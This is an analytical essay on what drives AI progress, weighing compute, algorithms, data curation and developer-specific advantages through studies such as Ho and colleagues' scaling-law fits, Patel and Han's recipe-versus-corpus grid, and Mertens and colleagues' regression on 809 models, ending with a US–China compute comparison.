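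With the standard harness, the official score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, a gain of 55 points without the adapter. The adapter helped a great deal, but getting close to 100% also required a strong model, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% even with both settings on. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore overstates the harness's role.

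A more elaborate harness may help a weaker model more. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands' harness. The model's official score is 30.16%. Strands was testing its own product, and the two scores may come from different games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers report top scores only on hidden tasks, because developers can overfit their systems to public ones.

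It can also take many changes to make a good harness. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a system built around an open Chinese model. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, using a single graphics card. Its agents tested guesses about each game in short bursts of moves, and saved confirmed rules and useful scripts in files. Frieder also compressed the model, sped up its output and trained it further with reinforcement learning. He attributes the result to many such choices working together, not to any single component. This is closer to Hanson's picture of innovation than OpenAI's two settings are.

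### More than a better algorithm

Post-training usually adds data along with a new method. R1-Zero trained on roughly 208,000 different questions, judging by the number of steps and passes through the data, and each needed an answer that a program could check. For R1, DeepSeek added about 800,000 fine-tuning examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). DeepSeek also used 66,000 pairs of answers to train a judge of helpfulness and 106,000 labelled prompts to train a judge of safety.

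Even if GRPO is free to copy, a competitor would still need problems to train on, and those are expensive. The same post in Epoch AI's newsletter puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on data in the billions of dollars, including the cost of tasks and simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning.

Some of the gain on a benchmark may also come from tuning to that benchmark. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles. Beam 1.0, a general-purpose model from Reflection, scored 23.5% in ARC Prize's own tests. The smaller model may be better at these puzzles, but that doesn't make it more capable overall.

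Reinforcement learning also depends on how good the base model already is. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they earn the same reward (leaving format aside), and the model learns nothing from that question. For a model that solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^{16}$$

This probability is 94% if $p$ is 16%, about R1-Zero's average AIME score at the start of training. It falls to 15% if $p$ is 1%, and to 1.6% if $p$ is 0.1%. A developer with a weak base model could therefore run the same algorithm and gain very little on hard problems. Easier problems would help, and so would more attempts per question, but the extra attempts need more compute.

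Part of what looks like a gain from reasoning training actually comes from the earlier pretraining. DeepSeek worked around this for smaller models by training them on the outputs of its large reasoning model, which gave them strong reasoning abilities too. Only developers who can get a stronger model's outputs can do this.

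## How much of past progress came from algorithms rather than compute or data?

Controlled experiments measure one change at a time, and only the changes somebody chose to test. To estimate the combined effect of all improvements in method, researchers study past models and credit algorithms with whatever improvement extra compute doesn't explain.

In its 2026 review of such estimates, Epoch AI calls the residual "software progress", because it includes better data as well as better algorithms.

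### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early estimate in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, and avoided much of the guesswork by retraining the models. They measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning in 2012. They trained public versions of the later designs on the same collection of labelled photographs, ImageNet, and recorded the compute each network had used by the time the right label was among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the pictures. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means that efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

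The gain came in several steps. GoogLeNet was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet, MobileNet 11 times, two versions of ShuffleNet 21 and 25 times, and EfficientNet 44 times. The largest step, from AlexNet to GoogLeNet, makes up 39% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Progress was therefore less concentrated in a single step than in language models, where the switch to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. Each new network combined several changes, so the individual improvements were smaller than these steps.

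Since every network learned from the same pictures, better data contributed nothing to the 44x gain. But the figure depends on some minor choices. Changing the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden drops often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four, although it barely affected their final accuracy. AlexNet was within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x.

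The choice of performance target matters even more. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that estimates made this way can vary about tenfold depending on the benchmark and the score to be reached. An old design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer methods seem to have added little. But it might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one, so nearly all the progress seems to come from better methods.

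Hernandez and Brown think 44x is probably too low, partly because the comparison starts with AlexNet and leaves out any gains AlexNet made over earlier models. Progress was also faster in translation, where the Transformer used 61 times less compute to match a design from three years earlier.

### Language models, 2012 to 2023

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula to published results, which was far cheaper than retraining hundreds of language models would have been. They collected more than 400 models, dating from 2012 to 2023, and had enough information to use about 231 of them. They compared the models' performance using their loss on passages from Wikipedia and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text.

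The formula is the Chinchilla scaling law with a time trend added:

$$L = A\,N^{-\alpha}\,e^{-pt} + B\,D^{-\beta}\,e^{-qt}$$

As before, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The publication date is $t$, in years from a fixed starting point, and $p$ and $q$ set how fast the two parts of the loss fall over time. The exponential factors allow the loss to fall each year for a model of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Data efficiency grows at a yearly rate of $q/\beta$ and parameter efficiency at $p/\alpha$. Together, these rates give the growth in compute efficiency.

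A formula like this uses models at every level of performance, so it doesn't depend on a single target. But *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that it needs a lot of data and assumes a particular scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions and compared how well each predicted the performance of models they had left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

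The well-known figure of 22,000x is an extrapolation of this trend from 2014 to 2023. No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain as large as 10,000x. The total is also very sensitive to the halving time. Over nine years, a halving time of 7.5 months gives about 22,000x, but the preferred estimate of 8.4 months gives about 7,400x. The ends of its confidence interval give roughly 190x and 17,000,000x.

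Over the same years, the compute developers used grew about a millionfold. If algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient, compute supplied 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, and algorithms 42%. Ho and colleagues also estimated each factor's share of the improvement in predictions directly, by averaging what it adds over every order in which the factors could be added. By that method, larger models and datasets account for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%.

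Most of the estimated algorithmic contribution came from using data more efficiently. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, for example, data efficiency accounted for about 17% of the improvement and parameter efficiency for about 2%. This could reflect better data, but Ho and colleagues say their formula can't separate better data from better use of it. In its review, Epoch AI also calls the evidence weak, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed which kind of efficiency contributed more.

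The formula is a poor test of whether progress comes in jumps, because it assumes smooth yearly improvement and so counts part of any sudden gain as steady progress. Adding a separate term for the Transformer gave an estimated gain of 7.2x from that architecture, about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale, with a wide confidence interval of 3.3x to 46x. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated a much larger gain of 77x at 2017 levels of compute.

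### When better methods and more compute go together

Ho and colleagues' formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption could badly distort the result. Some developers have better methods than others, and developers choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If method quality and compute are correlated, the regression overestimates or underestimates the effect of compute.

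An invented example shows how. Suppose that ten times the compute raises a model's score by 10 points, and that better methods raise every developer's score by 5 points a year, the same gain as from 3.2 times the compute. A small developer uses 1e22 FLOP in the first year and 1e23 in the second. A large developer uses ten times as much each year. The table gives their scores in three cases and the progress in methods that a regression of score on compute and time would estimate.

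| The large developer's methods | Small, year 1 | Large, year 1 | Small, year 2 | Large, year 2 | Estimated yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the small one's | 40 | 50 | 55 | 65 | 3.2x |
| Better, by 5 points | 40 | 55 | 55 | 70 | none |
| Worse, by 5 points | 40 | 45 | 55 | 60 | 100x |

The true gain is 3.2x a year in every row. When the large developer has better methods, its first model gets the same score as the small developer's second model, trained a year later with the same 1e23 FLOP, so a year of research appears to have achieved nothing. When the large developer has worse methods, the score at 1e23 FLOP rises by 10 points in a year. Tenfold compute also appears to add only 5 points, so the regression treats the 10-point rise as a hundredfold gain.

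The estimates understate algorithmic progress if developers with better methods also use more compute, and can overstate it only if those developers use less. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible. A company that is good at research may also be good at collecting data and raising money. But a company that only wants to have the leading model has less reason to pay for a huge training run if its methods already put it ahead.

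He offers some evidence that the estimates are too high. In experiments that hold methods fixed, the exponent $\beta$, which measures how much additional data helps, is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. Since the growth rate of data efficiency is $q/\beta$, a value of $\beta$ that is nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast.

Here "nine times" applies to the growth rate, not the total. If the correction held for parameters as well as data, efficiency would have grown by about 13% a year instead of tripling, and the 22,000x gain would shrink to about 3x. A 3x total is hard to believe because most estimates of the Transformer's gain alone are well above that. Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

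One likely reason is that the fitted formula has no floor on the loss. If a quarter of a model's loss is above the floor, more data can reduce only that quarter. The total loss then falls more slowly, and fitting a formula without a floor would give an exponent of about 0.09 instead of 0.37. This wouldn't distort the estimated rate of progress much, because $q$ would shrink by about the same factor. When Ho and colleagues included a floor, their halving time changed little.

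Even a moderate correlation between the size of a dataset and the quality of the methods could distort the estimated rate of progress, though. Whitfill simulated this with the dataset sizes and dates that Ho and colleagues had collected, and set the true rate at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking these numbers too seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much methods differ between developers.

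### Newer estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem. It combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability, then measures the value of extra compute within three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family differ in size but share the same algorithms and data, so differences in method can't be mistaken for the effect of compute.

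They assumed that capability follows

$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b$$

where $F$ is training compute and $b$ represents the quality of the software. In the Llama families, $k$ averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, leaving out distilled ones, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is then

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 5.9$$

or about 6x. When they followed the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable ones, they got about 9x.

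These figures depend heavily on which Llama family is used to estimate $k$. Llama 2 gives 4x a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. More compute seemed to improve the Llama 3.1 models less, so the method attributes more of the progress to software. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1x and 50x. The method also assumes that extra compute improves other developers' models as much as Meta's, and that the gain from better software is the same at every scale.

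Epoch AI's review collects this estimate and several others. The main central estimates of pretraining progress range from 3x to 16x a year, with error bars spanning about 1.1x to 300x. Updated data has widened the interval around Ho and colleagues' original 3x estimate to 1.5x to 64x. The reviewer, who also worked on the 22,000x estimate, calls Whitfill's objection potentially devastating but still thinks software efficiency increases several-fold each year, because different approaches support that conclusion.

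Some of these approaches look for models that reach the same capability with less and less compute, which can give absurd results when only two models are compared. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to $5^{12}$, or about 240 million times, over a year.

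Training compute has been growing about 4.1-fold a year, so software progress of 3x a year would account for roughly 44% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. At the reviewer's best guess of 10x a year, the share would be roughly 62%, and his 80% interval implies a share between one third and nearly three quarters.

Even a 10x yearly gain in efficiency is hard to explain by better algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model should be about a million times as efficient. Yet the two designs are fairly similar. Some of the difference may come from methods whose gains grow with compute, but the reviewer suspects that most of it comes from data.

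### Seven recipes and seven bodies of text

To separate the effects of data and algorithms, researchers have to change one while holding the other fixed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published such an experiment in September 2026, and Gundlach and colleagues now cite it as a sign that newer datasets could have a larger effect than older ones did.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han picked one published training recipe and one public text corpus. A recipe includes the architecture, the optimizer, the initial settings and the learning-rate schedule. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model. The oldest corpus was OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest was UltraFineWeb, which contains filtered pages from across the web.

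Patel and Han trained combinations of these at five compute budgets from 1e17 to 1e19 FLOP, including all 49 combinations at 3.16e18 FLOP. At each budget, they looked for the best balance between model size and training tokens. All the models used the same tokenizer. They couldn't compare the models by loss, because each had learned from different text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

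At 1e19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute, while switching from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute. That is about 1.51x a year from data and 1.24x a year from the model recipe.

The two kinds of improvement also seemed largely independent. A formula that gives each recipe and each corpus a fixed number of points explains 88% of the variation in scores across the grid. Some of the remaining 12% must be noise, because Patel and Han trained only one model for each combination. They conclude that developers mostly don't need a particular corpus to benefit from a better recipe, or the other way round.

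The compute figures fit this less well. If the 12x gain from data and the 3.7x gain from the recipe were independent, they should multiply to about 44x. But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and corpus directly with the 2025 pair, the gain was 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. Attributing the full 12x to data leaves only about 1.25x for the recipe, while attributing 3.7x to the recipe leaves about 4x for data. Data's share of the joint gain is therefore between about half and nine tenths on a logarithmic scale.

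Patel and Han give several reasons for caution, and the most important is that the benefit of filtering may depend on model size. Filtering helps small models a lot because they have little capacity to spare for useless text, but large models have more capacity and might do better with more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering could leave large models with so little text that they would have to train on it dozens of times.

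But larger runs would also put the older corpora at a disadvantage. OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 1e19 FLOP trains on about 6 billion tokens, while a run of 1e22 FLOP would have to go through the whole corpus about 20 times. Another filtered dataset produced a 10x gain, according to its creators, in a study that used 1e20 to 1e22 FLOP. If that claim is right, much of the advantage remains in runs up to 1,000 times as large as Patel and Han's largest.

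Part of the 12x may also reflect how closely the newer corpora match these particular tests. The Pile, a corpus from the middle of the period, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. It contains patents, legal opinions, scientific papers and computer code, which probably don't help much with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. It might have beaten OpenWebText on a test of legal or programming knowledge.

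Patel and Han also couldn't tune every setting and concentrated on the peak learning rate, so they expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars.

The 3.7x figure probably also leaves out much of what model research has achieved. Many model changes mainly make larger training runs possible, by keeping them stable or fitting them into available memory. At 1e19 FLOP these problems hardly arise, so solving them saves little compute.

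This may help explain why the joint gain was only 15x, when progress of 3x a year would have produced about 730x over the same six years. Patel and Han also left out better tokenizers, synthetic text and material written by paid experts.

### The case that most progress comes from data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, had already proposed nearly the same experiment and said he would bet that the datasets mattered more. In its review, Epoch AI considers his the best argument that data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

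Millidge argues that few algorithmic changes have had a massive effect in recent years, apart from reinforcement learning on checkable problems. His main example is Qwen3, which performs far better than the older Llama 2 despite having an almost identical architecture and training setup. He attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He also cites the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled data. Each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he thinks most of it came from the large AI companies.

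He compares the newer models to a student whose parents have prepared them for one exam since birth. The student will do much better on that exam than an equally gifted child who has never seen anything like it, but not on everything else. Llama 2, for example, probably still knows more about obscure internet forums than Qwen3. If he is right, a model trained on better data may be ahead mainly on the skills its developers chose to teach.

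Millidge acknowledges that this is an argument from experience, and the example doesn't compare models at equal compute. Qwen3's dataset was also larger than Llama 2's, so some of the difference must come from compute. Spending is also a weak guide, since it measures what companies pay for data, not what they gain from it.

A dispute over three older model families shows how hard the question is to settle without an experiment. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* notes that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, from 2023, on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, with about a tenth of the compute. The post treats this as evidence of better methods, although no algorithm in DeepMind's paper obviously explains it. A reply points out that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. The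 other two families were trained on the Pile, the corpus that did so badly in Patel and Han's experiment. Data is therefore the more likely explanation, but nobody has tested it by training Gopher on the Pile.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attempts a fuller breakdown of the drop in training cost for nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. The suggested split is 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from running them more efficiently on the chips, and 8x from better data. These factors are guesses chosen to multiply to 600, but data is again the largest.

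Data seems to play a much smaller role when progress is measured by loss. In an earlier version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction fell short of 22,000x by a factor of only 3.2. One reader noted that this could be taken to mean that data had contributed at most about 3x since 2012, but argued against that reading because both figures rest on loss, which better data may hardly affect. Fogelson, a coauthor, replied that they don't claim that data must fill the gap, or that it explains improvements in capabilities more broadly.

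Data can have a large effect on benchmarks even if its effect on loss is small, so the shortfall doesn't cap the value of data. For example, training on a million worked mathematics problems might greatly raise a model's score on a mathematics test without making it much better at predicting Wikipedia. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by that paper's lead author, comes close to this view. It treats the data explanation as more plausible for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, than for general prediction.

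The same post gives another reason to doubt some of the larger estimates for data. The programmer Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag by training on fewer than 30 billion tokens of modern, filtered text, while GPT-2 had probably used about 100 billion. Some of this apparent 3x to 4x gain from better data may come from having less repetition, because GPT-2 was trained on a small corpus perhaps ten times over, while Karpathy's model was trained on fresh text throughout. OpenAI might have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently just by collecting more text of the same quality. The post estimates that for datasets of equal size, the gain from quality alone is 2x to 4x.

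### Is filtering data an algorithm?

How often to repeat a text is a decision about training, so it counts as method, even though repetition can make a corpus look better or worse than it is. Filtering is harder to classify as method or data. Most of the corpora in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same public collection of web pages, Common Crawl, and differ in how people extracted and chose the text. To make some of the newer corpora, researchers trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model, then ran it over the whole collection.

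Such a filter is itself an algorithm. A developer can describe it in a paper, and an employee can take the idea to a competitor. The text that comes out of it is data. If filtering counts as a method, most of what Patel and Han call data progress becomes algorithmic progress, and the estimates change a great deal:

| Estimate | Gain from methods if curation counts as data | Gain from methods if curation counts as a method |
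|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, 2019 to 2025 | 3.7x | about 15x |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, GPT-2 to nanochat | 12.5x | 100x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 3,360x | about 10,000x |

The right-hand column attributes all of the data gain to curation, which overstates curation's share because some of the gain comes from more text or different sources. The last row uses Gundlach and colleagues' rough upper estimate of 3x for data. Curation makes up about 12% of that row's total gain on a logarithmic scale, compared with 45% in the nanochat row and at least half in Patel and Han's experiment.

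The choice also affects how much of overall progress to credit to algorithms. If software improves 3x a year and compute grows 4.1x a year, software supplies 44% of the growth in effective compute. If data accounts for between half and nine tenths of software's share, as in Patel and Han's experiment, recipes alone supply about 4% to 21%. This calculation is very rough because it applies results from small models on easy tests to a trend in the loss of much larger models.

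For gaps between developers, it matters more whether a competitor could reproduce the advantage. Anyone with the filter and enough computing power can run it on Common Crawl and get much the same corpus. But knowing the method isn't enough if the advantage comes from millions of scanned books, solutions written by paid experts, or the outputs of a stronger model that nobody else can use. Patel and Han tested only public corpora, so any developer could have got their 12x gain by downloading a different corpus.

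## How far do AI developers differ at the same level of compute?

Every developer can use public corpora, so a gap between developers must come from something that one has and the others lack. Mertens and colleagues call this "secret sauce". They looked for it by checking whether some developers' models score higher than others' after accounting for compute and release date, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

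### A regression on 809 models

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, adjusted so that random guessing earns zero. The regression is

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

The left side is the log-odds of model $i$'s score, $y_i$. On the right, after a constant, are four possible sources of a high score:

- $\beta_c \log_{10} c_i$ is the effect of training compute, $c_i$. Each tenfold increase adds 0.79.
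- $\delta_t$ is an effect for the period in which the model came out. It is the same for every developer, so it stands for shared progress. There are three periods of nine to twelve months.
- $\nu_j$ is an effect for the developer. Ten major developers each have their own, and the rest fall into three groups by the average size of their models. The group of small developers is the baseline.
- $\varepsilon_i$ is the residual, whatever is left over for that particular model.

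Dividing any of the last three by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result turns it into a compute-equivalent gain. The last period's effect is 0.692, for example, so shared progress was worth

$$10^{0.692/0.789} \approx 7.5$$

The middle period's effect is 0.702, slightly higher than the last period's. If these estimates are right, all of the shared progress happened between the first and middle periods. That is hard to believe, and the changing mix of models may be affecting the estimate.

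Mertens and colleagues also tested whether extra compute improves newer models more than older ones, as it should if newer methods help most at large scale. The effect of a tenfold increase in compute rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the rise is smaller than its standard error.

### The developers' advantages

The table converts the published developer effects into compute-equivalent gains over the small developers. The ranges are rough 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

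| Developer | Gain over small developers | Rough range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61x | 41x to 92x |
| Microsoft | 60.5x | 37x to 99x |
| 01-AI | 23x | 9x to 57x |
| xAI | 13x | 0.2x to 950x |
| OpenAI | 10x | 0.2x to 550x |
| Anthropic | 9x | 0.2x to 380x |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7x | 2x to 22x |
| Google | 6x | 2x to 19x |
| Meta | 5x | 1x to 23x |
| DeepSeek | 2.3x | 0.6x to 8x |

Microsoft's 60.5x advantage is very large and would raise a score from 50% to about 80%. DeepSeek, the company best known for efficiency, ranks last.

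The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too uncertain to show that these companies use compute any better than small developers do. Their models are much larger than the small developers' models, so the comparison assumes that compute has the same effect across that range, which is probably false. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' 122 models into a smaller and a larger half by compute, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.10 in the smaller half but only 0.47 in the larger half.

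A developer effect also covers much more than algorithms. Mertens and colleagues include good datasets, teacher models and engineering skill in it. A company that buys expert-written exercises could have the same developer effect as one that invents a better optimizer.

### What Microsoft's figure owes to small models

Microsoft's best-known models from this period are the small Phi models. Microsoft trained them largely on carefully filtered web pages and textbook-style material written by larger models. Such data could raise Microsoft's estimate without any better training algorithm.

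The regression counts only the compute used to train the small model. Suppose a model trained with 1e22 FLOP scores as well as a small developer's model trained with 6e23, a gain of 60x. If a teacher model trained with 1e24 FLOP generated the training text, the whole project used more compute than the small developer did. Microsoft still saves compute if the teacher already existed or can teach many students, but a competitor without a teacher couldn't get 60x by copying the training method. The advantage might also be smaller on other tasks, because textbook-style text is unusually good preparation for a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

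Microsoft's lead over DeepSeek seems mostly limited to small models. Based on the published coefficients, the lead is about 20x in the smaller half of the major developers' models and about 1.3x in the larger half. Neither number separates the effect of synthetic text from the effects of the other things Microsoft did differently. To isolate it, someone would have to train the same small model with and without the synthetic text, and test both versions on material unlike that text.

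Nvidia's top ranking has a similar weakness. Its Minitron 4B is the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15%, and its recorded compute is about a fiftieth of that of Google's Flan UL2, the first model to reach that score. Mertens and colleagues attribute this reduction about equally to company methods and shared progress. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and then training the smaller version to imitate the original. The recorded compute is enough for only about 100 billion tokens, so it can't include the original model's training.

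Nvidia's estimated efficiency also drops sharply in the half of the sample with larger models, where every other major developer comes out at least 20,000 times as efficient. No real difference in method could be that large. The sample probably contains very few large Nvidia models, and compute has a weaker effect on scores in that half, so a moderate difference in score becomes an enormous difference in estimated efficiency.

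### Differences within one company

Among major developers' models, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency was still 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th percentile after accounting for developer and date. The claim that one firm can train two models more than 40-fold apart in efficiency comes from this figure, but the figure pools models from all ten companies and compares models near the extremes. If the remaining variation follows a bell curve, two models picked at random from the same company would typically differ by about 4x.

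Some of that 4x comes from fine-tuning and errors in the compute figures rather than from differences in efficiency. About 770 of the leaderboard entries in the data come from 211 base models, because developers often release several fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model. These versions usually get the base model's compute figure, so any difference in their scores counts as a difference in efficiency. And if an outsider's estimate of a model's compute is three times too high, the model looks a third as efficient as it is.

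These estimates also depend on the benchmark. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles is 186x rather than 41x, and shared progress is 11x rather than 7.5x. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers targeted mathematics, which would make those developers look very efficient on this test but ordinary on most others.

Still, errors and targeting probably don't explain everything. Compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among the major developers' models. Developer effects account for 14–34%, depending on the sample, and the residual for 32–47%. Even if half of the residual were noise, compute would leave much of the variation unexplained.

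### Compute at the frontier

For the best models, Mertens and colleagues reach a much stronger conclusion about compute, attributing 80–90% of frontier performance to it. That percentage depends on the chosen starting point, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The change from one leading model to a later one is easier to interpret.

The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%. In the last period it was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6% and used about 5,000 times the compute. The log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole rise. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two companies added 0.3. The residual subtracted 1.3, which means GPT-4.5 scored much worse than expected for an OpenAI model with its estimated compute.

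That estimate, about 4e27 FLOP, comes from an outside website. If the true number were a tenth of that, compute's contribution would fall to 2.1 and most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency would disappear, but compute would still be by far the largest factor.

To check that such guesses weren't driving the result, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. The last frontier model is then DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2%, and compute still appears to contribute 1.5 of a rise of about 1.8. But they put V3's training compute at about 6e25 FLOP, which the usual formula gives only if it counts all 671 billion of V3's parameters. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses just 37 billion of them for each token. Counting only those gives about 3.3e24 FLOP, roughly 18 times less.

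This changes the result a great deal, because V3 would then have used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which would account for about 0.5 of the 1.8. Better methods, better data and distillation would account for the other 1.3 or so, a gain over a year and a half equivalent to using about 50 times as much compute. The 0.79 slope might also change if other mixture-of-experts models in the sample have the same problem.

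The claim about the frontier depends heavily on which model the comparison ends with. Compute explains all of the difference if it ends with GPT-4.5, but about a quarter if it ends with V3. V3 may be an unusually favourable case, since people remember it for its efficiency, but GPT-4.5 is an unusually unfavourable one.

The sample also leaves out reasoning models, because Mertens and colleagues had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they added ten reasoning models, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor. This omission has since become more important. Epoch AI finds that its capability index has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

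### Two countries with unequal compute

Comparing developers in the United States and China is a different kind of test. They read the same papers and work on the same problems, but US export controls have kept many of the best chips out of China. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as TIME reports. If Chinese models are nearly as good with far less compute, something other than compute must be making up the difference.

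Estimates of the American compute advantage over China are fairly consistent. Dan Wang, a writer on China, puts it at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projected about ten to one in December 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

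Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, but the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China's total compute would be about 1.8 times as large at the high end as at the low end. The figure also depends on whether one counts chips by location or by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and companies can rent chips they don't own.

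The lag is harder to estimate. According to Epoch AI, US companies have developed every frontier model on its index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14. Wang puts the lag at 6 to 9 months. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that it was "several months or more".

Some of the disagreement comes from how people define a lag. Developers release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to measure the lag despite this. Suppose the best American model scored 142 in January and 150 in June, and a Chinese model scores 145 in September. The lag is three months if counted from the June model and eight if counted from the January model. A straight line between the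 two American models passes 145 in late February, which makes the lag about six months. scaling01 prefers fitting a line.

Converting points into months can also mislead. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged the best closed models by four months, or 8 points on its index, since January 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take seven months. The frontier may have been rising faster in 2026, but two analysts could still report very different lags from the same 8-point gap.

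### How much efficiency the lag implies

A simple calculation shows how much better Chinese developers would have to use their compute to explain these lags. Let $R$ be the American advantage in compute, $m$ the lag in months, and $g$ the yearly growth in effective compute at the frontier. A developer that is $m$ months behind has $g^{m/12}$ times less effective compute. If it has $R$ times less actual compute, its advantage in efficiency must be

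$$\frac{R}{g^{\,m/12}}$$

The *Meek Models* paper's figure for $g$ was about 14. With that growth rate:

| Lag | Compute ratio of 7 to 1 | Compute ratio of 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.9x | 4.1x |
| 7 months | 1.5x | 2.1x |
| 9 months | about 1x | 1.4x |

None of these advantages is large, and one is zero. Effective compute grows so quickly that a country with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods would be only about ten and a half months behind. China's seven-month lag is closer to that figure than to the years that some people expect from a tenfold disadvantage, so it is weaker evidence of remarkable algorithms than they would think.

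Faster software progress would make the Chinese advantage even smaller. If software efficiency grows 10x a year instead of 2.8x, $g$ is about 50, and a ten-to-one compute ratio with a seven-month lag implies no advantage.

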